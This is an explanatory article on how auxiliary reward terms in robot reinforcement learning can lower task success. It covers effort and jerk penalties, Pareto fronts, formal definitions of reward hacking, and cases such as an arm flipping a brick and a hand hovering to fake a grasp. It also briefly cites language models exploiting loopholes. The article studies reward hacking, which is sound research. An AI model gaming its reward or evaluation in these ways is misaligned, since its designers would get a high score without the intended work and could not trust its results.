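# When auxiliary rewards work against the task in robot reinforcement learning

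## Rewards in robot reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Robotics researchers use it to train arms, hands and legged machines, mostly in simulation, to make movements that are hard to program by hand. Designers rarely reward success alone, and add terms to the reward that guide the robot towards the goal or encourage smooth or efficient motion. A robot trained on the sum of these terms sometimes succeeds less often than it would have without some of the added ones.

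### The training loop

At each time step, the robot's controller receives an observation, such as the joint angles and the position of an object, and outputs an action, such as a target for each motor. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. In *Aero Hand Open* (2026), which describes a tendon-driven robot hand, the policy outputs a new action every 50 milliseconds. After each action, the simulator computes the reward, a single number, and the loop repeats.

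One attempt at the task is an episode. It ends when something final happens, such as success or a dropped object, or when a time limit runs out. The limits vary a good deal: Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, stop a simulated arm after 50 steps and a simulated walker after 1,000. What the policy should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

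$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its value and one 300 steps away for about 5%. Yonghyeon Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the sum of rewards stops at a time limit if the limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to keep data collection manageable, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward that would have come afterward.

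Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two common algorithms in this field. PPO, a policy-gradient method, runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates whether each action led to a better or worse return than the policy usually gets from that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable, with a clip that removes the incentive for large changes, and discards the batch after a few passes. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from steps that older versions of the policy took. It stores these steps, trains a second network (a critic) to predict the return of each action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns, with a bonus for staying random enough to explore. The reward is the only information either algorithm gets about what the designer intends.

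### Why success alone is a hard signal

The most direct reward for opening a cabinet is 1 when the cabinet is open and 0 otherwise. This is the task reward. It is sparse, meaning that it is zero at nearly every step, whereas a dense reward gives some feedback at almost every step. The robot's success rate is the share of test episodes in which it completes the task.

An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. To earn the reward of 1, the arm would have to find the handle, close the gripper on it and pull the right way by accident. Random motion also explores the space around a robot poorly. In *AnyPos*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2025) wanted varied movement data from two-armed robots, but found that random joint positions covered the workspace poorly and often made the robot collide with itself.

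The simplest policy-gradient update shows what this does to learning. From a batch of M episodes, the algorithm computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, G_t^{(i)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

and moves the network's parameters θ a small distance in that direction. The last factor is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more probable in the situation $s_t$, and the return $G_t$ sets how far to go. If no episode in the batch succeeds, every return is zero, so the whole update is zero and the policy stays as it was. Suppose a random arm succeeded once in 10,000 episodes. A batch of 4,000 episodes would then contain no success about two times in three. Most of the remaining batches would contain exactly one, which is thin evidence about which of its many actions mattered. PPO and SAC are more refined than this formula, but they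 can't extract a preference from rewards that are all the same either.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, trained PPO on 29 simulated tasks, 24 of them manipulation tasks with a 0-or-1 task reward. Policies trained on the task reward alone generally did worse at the task than policies trained on the dense rewards supplied with the benchmarks. Those dense rewards were heavily engineered, so the result may not carry over to dense rewards designed with less effort.

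### The weighted sum

The usual way to make a reward dense is to add terms to it. Any reward or penalty added to the task reward is an auxiliary term, and each comes with a weight, the number that multiplies it:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \sum_i w_i\, r_t^{(i)}$$

*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) includes the code for a real reward function, with every weight. The robot is a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered hand that the policy controls through 20 action values. It has to turn a cube to match a target orientation. The reward at each step is the sum of the following terms, where θ is the angle in radians between the cube's current and target orientations.

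| Term | Weight | What it is for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cube to its target position, in metres | −10 | Keeps the cube in place in the hand | −0.5 at 5 cm |
| 1 / (θ + 0.1) | 1 | Pays more as the cube nears the target orientation | 0.3 at half a turn, 10 at a perfect match |
| Sum of the squared action values | −0.0002 | Restrains the motors | −0.004 if all 20 values equal 1 |
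| 1 if θ is within the success tolerance | 250 | Rewards the task itself | 250 |
| 1 if the cube is 0.24 m or more from its target position | 0 | Would punish a drop, but is switched off | 0 |

Only the bonus of 250 measures success. The distance and orientation terms are included so that a hand that has never succeeded still scores higher for a cube that is nearly right than for one that is upside down. The orientation term rises steeply near the target, from 2 to 10 over the last 0.4 radians. Dropping the cube has no separate penalty, although a cube on the floor scores badly on the distance term.

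The weights in a reward can be compared only after multiplying each one by the size of its term, because the terms have different units. In the Shadow Hand reward, the action penalty is so small that the hand would need more than 60,000 steps at that level of effort to cancel a single bonus. The in-hand rotation reward in *Aero Hand Open* has much larger penalties relative to the task reward. It adds the cube's rotation speed about the vertical axis with weight 1, a fall with weight −100, and the squared change in the motor command since the previous step with weight −1. The designers multiply the sum by the control period of 0.05 seconds. One fall therefore cancels the reward from five seconds of rotation at one radian per second, and the hand also loses any later reward because the episode ends. A change of length 1 in the command vector cancels the reward for rotating at that speed during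 that step. The penalty on command changes therefore works against the task at every step, and the designers have to get its weight right.

Researchers also write the sum in different ways, which matters when comparing their numbers. Lee and colleagues add the auxiliary part to the task reward with a free weight λ. Freitag and colleagues use one weight w between 0 and 1 for both parts:

$$r_w = (1-w)\, r_{\text{base}} + w\, r_{\text{aux}}$$

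Raising w in this version increases the weight on the auxiliary reward and reduces the weight on the base reward. The ratio of auxiliary to base weight is one to three at w = 0.25 and three to one at w = 0.75. These ratios don't account for the raw sizes of the two rewards, so the rewards may not have equal influence at w = 0.5.

Some rewards use the larger of two values instead of adding every term. For a task where an arm stacks one cube on another, Makoviychuk and colleagues take the larger of these: the reward for a finished stack, with weight 16, or the sum of the terms for reaching, lifting and aligning the cube, with weights 0.1, 1.5 and 2. The finished stack is therefore worth over four times as much as the intermediate stages combined.

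### Shaping terms and behavioural terms

Auxiliary terms come in two kinds, and the difference decides how much a loss of success should bother the designer.

A shaping term is only a means. The rewards for reaching, lifting and aligning the cube are shaping terms: nobody wants an arm that hovers near cubes, and the terms exist because an arm that hovers near cubes is more likely to stumble on grasping one. A designer could delete them once the robot had learned to stack, and lose nothing. (One special form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most shaping terms do not have that form.)

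A behavioural term describes how the robot should move, and the designer may want that for its own sake. Freitag and colleagues add three such terms to simulated arm tasks, where $a_t$ is the action and $\dot q_t$ the vector of joint velocities:

- smoothness, $-\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert$, against abrupt changes of command;
- jerk, $-\lVert \dot q_t - \dot q_{t-1}\rVert$, against mechanical stress and vibration;
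- effort, $-\lVert a_t\rVert$, against wasted energy.

Their jerk term is actually a penalty on acceleration, whereas jerk in mechanics is the rate at which acceleration changes. Its purpose is clear enough, though, since jerky motion can damage a real robot. Papers across this literature use labels loosely. Makoviychuk and colleagues call the Shadow Hand's action penalty a smoothness cost, but it penalises large actions rather than changes in actions, so it is an effort term by the definitions above.

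The same preference can also be written as a positive reward instead of a penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives a robot with legs and an arm a smoothness reward that is highest when the commands do not change and shrinks towards zero as the changes grow. The stated aim is to prevent oscillations that could destabilise the robot or waste energy. In either form, a robot that holds still scores almost perfectly on all of these terms. This is harmless if the rest of the reward gives the robot enough incentive to move.

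One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the designer would still want the term if the robot already succeeded every time. The designer would then have no use for the reaching and lifting terms, but may well still want those for effort or jerk.

Some terms are hard to classify. The reward for dexterous hands in *UniCross* (2026) groups penalties on wrist speed and joint torque with a penalty for dropping the object, under the heading of stable and efficient manipulation, but dropping the object is a task failure rather than a matter of style. The command-change penalty in *Aero Hand Open* is even harder to classify. It keeps commands within the speed that the servos can reach and smooth enough for the policy to work on the physical hand after training in simulation. Smoothness is therefore a condition of success on the physical hand, though not in the simulator. A designer who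 removed the term because it lowered the simulated success rate might end up with a physical hand that performs worse.

Terminology also differs between papers. Freitag and colleagues count shaping terms as part of the base reward and use "auxiliary" only for behavioural terms. Lee and colleagues use "heuristic reward" for the entire dense reward, including penalties. So when a paper reports that auxiliary or heuristic rewards hurt performance, it helps to check which terms the label covers.

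### The simulated test beds

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a handful of simulators and task collections. Simulation makes it practical to train the same robot many times under different reward weights, which a fair comparison requires. But simulated gearboxes do not wear out, which biases the results against jerk penalties. An experiment can measure how much a penalty reduces success, but not the damage it would have prevented.

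NVIDIA's Isaac Gym runs both the physics and the policy training on a graphics processor, so one processor can simulate tens of thousands of robots at once. Makoviychuk and colleagues used it to train the Shadow Hand to turn a cube, which took about 35 minutes of training. Bi-DexHands, which runs on the same simulator, is a set of tasks for a pair of dexterous hands, such as throwing and catching, opening doors and unscrewing bottle caps. *ManiSkill3* (2024) presents another simulator for graphics processors, with a wide range of robot tasks that includes picking up a cube, pulling one with a tool and standing a peg upright. In the Fetch tasks, which OpenAI released in 2018, a simulated arm reaches for a point, or pushes, slides or carries an object to one, and the standard reward is sparse. The DeepMind Control Suite mostly covers movement and balance, with bodies such as a walker, a fish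 and a finger that spins an object. Its tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for doing the task, and the versions that Freitag and colleagues started from have no penalty for effort.

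## When a trade-off counts as a specification failure

A lower success rate is not enough to show that the reward is wrong. A designer who penalises jerky motion expects the robot to fail slightly more often, because an arm that moves smoothly takes longer to reach the handle and sometimes runs out of time. If the success rate falls from 96% to 94% and the gearboxes last twice as long, most people would accept that trade-off.

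A loss of task performance counts as a specification failure when the reward as written produces it and the designer, on seeing the robot's behaviour, would not accept it. If the designer would accept the loss, it is a trade-off. If the reward ranks behaviours correctly but the algorithm never finds the good ones, the loss is an optimisation failure.

Reward hacking is narrower than specification failure. It means scoring well on the proxy reward, the total reward that the algorithm optimises, through behaviour that doesn't do the intended task. Suppose a heavy effort penalty makes an arm pull too weakly, so that it tries to open every cabinet but fails on a third of them. This is a specification failure but not reward hacking, because the arm is still attempting the task.

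Designers can also test a reward function by asking people which of two attempts at the task is better and checking that the better one has the higher return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

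Knox and colleagues also explain why the purpose of a reward term matters. If the designer values both low fuel cost and few collisions for their own sake, and the weights are right, trading one against the other can raise the overall value. A shaping term has no value of its own, so a policy that gives up success to collect more of it benefits nobody. This applies to a reward for reaching towards the handle, but when a jerk penalty lowers success, the designer has to judge whether the smoother motion is worth it.

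### The Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. From a point on the front, improving one objective always means worsening another.

Suppose training could produce five policies for opening a cabinet, and the total reward is the success rate minus a weight w times the effort (in arbitrary units).

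| Policy | Success rate | Effort | Weights at which it scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 10 | below 0.01 |
| Clumsy | 85% | 7 | none |
| Gentle | 90% | 4 | 0.01 to 0.225 |
| Feeble | 50% | 3 | none |
| Still | 0% | 0 | above 0.225 |

Gentle dominates Clumsy because it succeeds more often with less effort. The other four policies are on the front. Still is one of them, even though it never opens anything, because no other policy uses so little effort. Being on the front means only that no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other, so a policy there may be useless to the designer.

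A weight selects a point on the front whether or not that point is acceptable. The best policy opens the cabinet 90% of the time at w = 0.22 but does nothing at w = 0.23. A larger set of policies might make the decline more gradual, but the designer can't tell from the weight alone how steep it will be.

In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated Shadow Hand to press a block or turn a dial while avoiding "pain", a penalty for hitting objects at high speed. A very strong preference for avoiding pain produced a policy that always outputs zero-valued actions. They also used a toy problem with three actions to show how much a weight's effect depends on the reward's units. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the policy favoured the second objective, as intended. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20,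 the policy favoured the first objective under the same weights.

Feeble shows another limit of weights, because it is on the Pareto front but no value of w makes it the best policy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, the set of policies that some choice of linear weights makes optimal. If the front curves inwards, a weighted sum misses part of it. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) makes the same point about robot learning, where the front may have this shape. Missing Feeble does not matter, but the missed part could also contain the compromise the designer wanted, and no amount of weight tuning would find it. Other ways of combining objectives can reach such points. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version of a rule based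 on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point worked best on fronts that curve strongly inwards.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Can a designer choose a proxy that is safe to optimise however hard the algorithm pushes? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a formal answer. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π. A true reward and a proxy are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

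$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π′ to π improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more.

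Such safe simplifications disappear once the set of policies is rich enough. Over all policies that choose actions with some probability, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that may draw lots at the start of an episode and then follow one of two policies throughout. It runs as follows:

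1. Suppose the two rewards never disagree. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mixing the best and the worst in different proportions gives a scale for measuring any third policy. Say the third policy's true return equals that of a mixture with 70% of the best policy, and its proxy return equals that of a mixture with 50%.
3. A mixture with 60% then beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. That is a disagreement, which contradicts the first step.
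4. The contradiction goes away only if every policy has the same place on both scales, so that the rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same for ordinary policies that depend only on the current state, and even for the set of nearly optimal ones. For a finite list of policies, a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent always exists if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem.

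The result is too strong to be of much use to a robot designer. If the task reward is the true reward and the proxy adds a jerk penalty with a weight of one in a million, the pair is hackable unless the penalty happens to rank policies as the task does, even though nobody would notice the difference. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which a real arm doesn't have, but that doesn't make the result more useful. The definition also counts policies that do very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. One fix they suggest is to ignore disagreements in which the true returns differ by less than some margin, but the designer would have to set that margin, and so would again have to decide how much loss is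 acceptable.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted the ways in which a proxy can differ from the true reward. None of their environments has a robot arm, but the three kinds carry over easily:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. An arm should open a cabinet without much effort, but the effort penalty is so large that the arm barely pulls.
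- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. The designer wants the arm to grasp a cup and rewards closed fingers near the cup, which a fist beside the cup also satisfies.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small a region. The designer wants no hard collisions and penalises contact forces at the gripper, so the arm is free to hit the table with its elbow.

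"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine faulty proxy rewards in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a blood glucose simulator and an Atari game, using policies of different sizes. More capable policies often had higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly at some level of capability. One proxy replaced commuting time with average speed on a road where a car has to merge from a ramp. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast and left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

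Pan and colleagues counted only one of the four misweighted proxies as harmful, compared with three of the four ontological proxies and the single scope error. Nine cases are too few to rank the three types of error. One misweighted proxy they list as harmless, an Atari proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, lowered the true reward when training ran longer. All four misweighted proxies gave some consideration too little weight, so Pan and colleagues didn't test a penalty with too much weight, a case that matters for robot arms.

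The finding about capability dates from 2022 and comes from small networks trained from scratch. Later evidence is suggestive and comes mostly from outside robotics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about language models, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, but it draws no general conclusion about scale from such comparisons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers and argues that large models trained on internet data still game their objectives, sometimes more effectively than before. Anecdotes can show that this happens, but not how often.

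### Comparing with a reference policy

Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on this finding. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective over behaviour they can picture. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down once the policy does things ordinary drivers never do, such as parking on a ramp.

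Their definition needs a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (they call it the base policy) to represent the familiar behaviour. Let R be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy is reasonable if, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the two have a positive correlation:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

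Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and σ is the standard deviation, both under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy, $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$, so a mediocre policy that at least matches the reference doesn't count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

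The definition suggests a remedy, which is to optimise the proxy while staying close to the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The occupancy μ is how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The χ² divergence grows quickly when the new policy visits pairs that are rare under the reference policy. The penalty is strong when the correlation is weak, and it falls to zero when the correlation is perfect.

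Keeping a policy's occupancy close to that of a reference policy is a stricter requirement than keeping its individual actions close. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it takes the patient far outside the healthy range. The reference policy there had a true return of −72.6 thousand, and optimising the proxy freely lowered the return to −599 thousand. Optimising the proxy while keeping the occupancy close gave −47.6 thousand, not far from the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising only differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference. Similarly, a small bias in every motor command to a robot arm can add up until the hand misses the handle.

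Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to avoid this. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. After rescaling the proxy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, the problem reduces to

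$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

The first term rewards a high proxy score, and the second penalises movement away from the reference that the rise in the proxy score doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. But the designer still has to supply r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They searched over several values for each environment and chose values from 0.3 to 0.9.

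Both groups tested their methods on traffic, pandemic control, glucose control, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but neither used a robot arm.

### Four arms

Suppose a designer adds a jerk penalty, and a robot arm now opens a cabinet in 80 steps instead of 50, just as reliably. If the designer is content with the slower motion, this is not a specification failure. The formal definitions can give the wrong answer here if they treat the task reward as everything the designer values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and one at step 80 about 0.45. The slower arm therefore scores below a fast reference policy and would count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. To avoid this, the true reward has to include the gentleness the designer wanted, or the comparison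 should use success rates.

No designer wants a robot arm to stand still to save effort. To find out whether the reward or the learning algorithm is responsible, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the bad behaviour with that of a version changed just enough to remove the fault. If standing still has the higher return, the reward is wrong and the algorithm worked correctly. Discounting can be enough to cause this. Suppose opening the cabinet takes 50 steps, with an effort penalty of 0.018 per step, and earns 1 at the end. Without discounting, the attempt returns 0.1 and standing still returns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties total about 0.71 and the success is worth about 0.61, so standing still has the higher return.

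Sometimes the arm learns to stand still even though opening the cabinet would score higher. At w = 0.1 in the table of five policies, for example, Gentle scores 0.5 and Still scores 0. The arm may miss the better policy because its early, clumsy attempts were penalised for effort and earned nothing. Knox and colleagues describe the same risk for cars, which can learn not to move when the collision penalty is high. This is an optimisation failure because a better algorithm or starting policy might fix it. It is also a specification failure if the same algorithm learns the task once the designer lowers the penalty, since the penalty then causes the loss in performance even though the right policy still scores highest.

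*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated hand trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. A robot arm rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's bottom face flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. Both are specification failures and reward hacking under every definition above, provided that the reference policy does the task at least some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm could make matters worse, because a weaker one might never find the trick. Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" for a similar reason: it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective.

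Suppose a robot arm gets only a sparse task reward, never finds it, and still moves at random after a million attempts. The policy with the highest return is the one the designer wants, so this is an optimisation failure. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of auxiliary rewards, so in their sense one could blame the specification for giving too little guidance. A narrower sense that excludes auxiliary rewards is more practical, because the designer would then look to exploration, demonstrations or a shaping term instead of redefining success.

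This last arm would also be useless as a reference policy. If it never succeeds, its true reward never varies, so the correlation with a proxy is undefined. No other policy can have a lower success rate, either. To use the reference-policy definition on such a task, a designer first needs a policy that does the task reasonably well.

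## Added terms that make the wrong behaviour optimal

An added term can lower the success rate in two ways. It can make the best policy for the total reward differ from the best policy for the task, or it can leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to learn. More training may help with the second problem, but it makes the first one worse, because each increase in total reward takes the policy further from what the designer wanted.

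### A penalty that outweighs the task

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cube. Lifting takes 20 steps, costs 1 unit of effort per step and pays 10 at the end. Standing still costs nothing and pays nothing. If the designer subtracts effort with a weight w, the returns without discounting are

$$G_{\text{lift}} = 10 - 20w, \qquad G_{\text{still}} = 0$$

Lifting returns 8 at w = 0.1 and 2 at w = 0.4. Above w = 0.5 its return is negative, so the arm's best option is to do nothing.

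With the weight set to 0.6, lifting the cube returns −2 and standing still returns 0. A half-trained policy that lifts the cube in 40% of episodes and stands still in the rest has an average return of −0.8, which it can raise only by lifting less often. By the end of training, the return has risen to 0 and the success rate has fallen to 0%. A designer who watches only the return would think training had gone well, though a worse algorithm would have left the arm still lifting the cube in some episodes.

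The threshold also depends on the arm's skill. If the arm spends the full effort on each attempt but lifts the cube with probability p, its expected return is 10p − 20w, so standing still scores higher when w is above 0.5p. An arm that succeeds half the time therefore does better by standing still at any weight above 0.25. At weights between 0.25 and 0.5, an arm that lifted the cube every time would still score higher than one that stood still, but the arm may never become that reliable.

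When there are more than two policies to choose from, as in the table of five for opening a cabinet, raising the added term's weight may first make the arm gentler and only later make it stop.

Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, found a similar collapse with a collision penalty. They trained simulated pedestrians to walk to their goals, and the standard reward for arriving was 10. In a circle of 12 pedestrians, a penalty of about 0.05 per time step of contact worked best, and the success rate was lower with much larger or smaller penalties. At a crossing of two corridors with 50 pedestrians, they raised the penalty to as much as 20. One time step of contact then subtracted twice the reward for arriving, and most pedestrians stayed where they were.

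Standing still may not have been the best policy there. A perfectly coordinated crowd could cross without touching and collect every reward, so the pedestrians may have failed to learn how. But when pedestrians can't rely on one another, a small risk of contact is enough to make standing still the better choice. With other design choices, Kwiatkowski and colleagues often saw one group cross efficiently while the other stood still, which kept the success rate at 50%.

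### Rewards that end with success

A positive term can also change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an arm receives a reward of 0.9 for each step it spends near the goal and a reward of 5 for completing the task, which ends the episode. With 30 steps left, hovering near the goal yields a total of 27, while finishing at once yields 5. Hovering yields more whenever at least six steps remain.

If the policy can observe the remaining time, it can earn even more, 31.1 in total, by hovering for 29 steps and finishing the task on the last one. Its success rate might then look perfect, although it wastes the whole episode. A policy that can't observe the remaining time keeps hovering because it can't tell which step is the last.

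A larger bonus helps only if it exceeds the total reward the arm could earn by hovering. A bonus of 30 is enough with 30 steps left but not with 40. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever earns a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the bonus must be larger than 90.

Better training also hurts here, because a steadier arm is less likely to complete the task by accident. Early in training the arm shakes and may finish by chance. If that happens with probability 0.1 at each step, the arm finishes 96% of its episodes within 30 steps. Once training has steadied the arm and the probability is 0.01, it finishes only 26%.

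Kindle, Furrer and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-Body Control of a Mobile Manipulator using End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, anticipated a related loophole. They trained an arm on a moving base to bring its hand inside a small sphere and hold it there for 1.5 seconds. The holding reward builds up to 20 over that time, and completing the hold adds another 10 and ends the episode. Without a correction, the robot could withdraw its hand after 1.4 seconds, keep 18.7, and repeat the process without ever completing a hold. One visit every three seconds until the 120-second limit would yield about 750 before discounting. They prevented this by subtracting the accumulated holding reward as soon as the hand leaves the sphere.

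Paying for progress instead of position looks safer, since an arm that stops making progress stops earning. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a learned model for estimating how far along a manipulation task is, describes why this isn't enough. Let $\Phi_t$ be the estimated progress after t steps, and let the reward be the change in Φ at each step. Over a long episode the discounted sum of these changes is

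$$(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\gamma^2(\Phi_3-\Phi_2)+\dots = (1-\gamma)\big(\Phi_1+\gamma\Phi_2+\gamma^2\Phi_3+\dots\big)-\Phi_0$$

The last term depends only on the starting state. The rest of the right-hand side rewards the robot for every step it spends in a state with high progress, which makes it similar to the hovering reward.

Without a separate reward for success, the arm will still finish if finishing is safe, because the last bit of progress earns some reward. If finishing is risky, it may do better to stop. Suppose an arm has a peg at 95% progress. Pushing the peg in has a 90% chance of gaining 0.05 and a 10% chance of knocking the peg loose, which loses 0.5 that the arm can't recover. The expected gain is 0.045 − 0.05 = −0.005, so the arm does better to stop just short of the goal. *Robo-Dopamine* instead combines the task reward with a form of progress reward that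 leaves the best policy unchanged.

The opposite happens if each ordinary step loses reward, because a short episode then loses less. At −0.1 per step, a 50-step attempt loses 5, so a success reward of 5 only cancels the penalty, even if success is certain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023), a poorly shaped reward led a simulated agent to end the episode without trying the task. The paper's agents also struggled under other rewards, so the shaping was probably not the only problem. Most of the experiments rewarded the agent for reducing its distance to the goal. That discourages good solutions in which the agent uses one object to push another, since it may have to move away from the goal first.

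### The brick-stacking arm

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give one of the best-documented cases of reward terms going wrong on an arm. Their simulated arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and 7.5 seconds (150 steps) to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They built the reward from these terms:

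| Term | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Gripper is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Distance to the brick | Rises as the gripper approaches | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to the stacking site | Rises as the held brick approaches the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

With the stacking reward alone, the arm never learned the full task from the normal starting positions. With the grasp term added, it learned to grasp, but slowly. With the reach term as well, it learned to grasp much sooner but didn't get any further. Only the full set of terms led to stacking. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

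Popov and colleagues first ran into three failures. In one, the reach and grasp terms led the arm to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp term gives the same reward for any grip that lifts the brick off the table, so until the arm has stacked successfully, nothing in the reward favours a grip that works for stacking.

In another, the arm held on to the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain, letting go and settling the brick takes five steps without reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards. With the values in the table, holding the brick earns 0.25 × 100 = 25, and a successful stack earns 95. An arm that stacks successfully in fewer than 26% of its attempts therefore earns more by holding on. The distance term that got the arm past grasping raises this threshold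 to 53% if the arm can hold the brick right at the stacking site, where holding earns 0.5 per step.

For a skilled arm, stacking is clearly the best policy under these values. The refusal to stack may therefore have been a learning problem, unless the values were different when the failure occurred. Such anecdotes are often hard to interpret because one needs the full reward used at the time to tell whether a term moved the optimum.

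The third failure is the flipped brick. Popov and colleagues attribute it to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Their claim that the arm must be holding a brick that is 3 cm above the table is true only if the designer measures the height at a suitable point.

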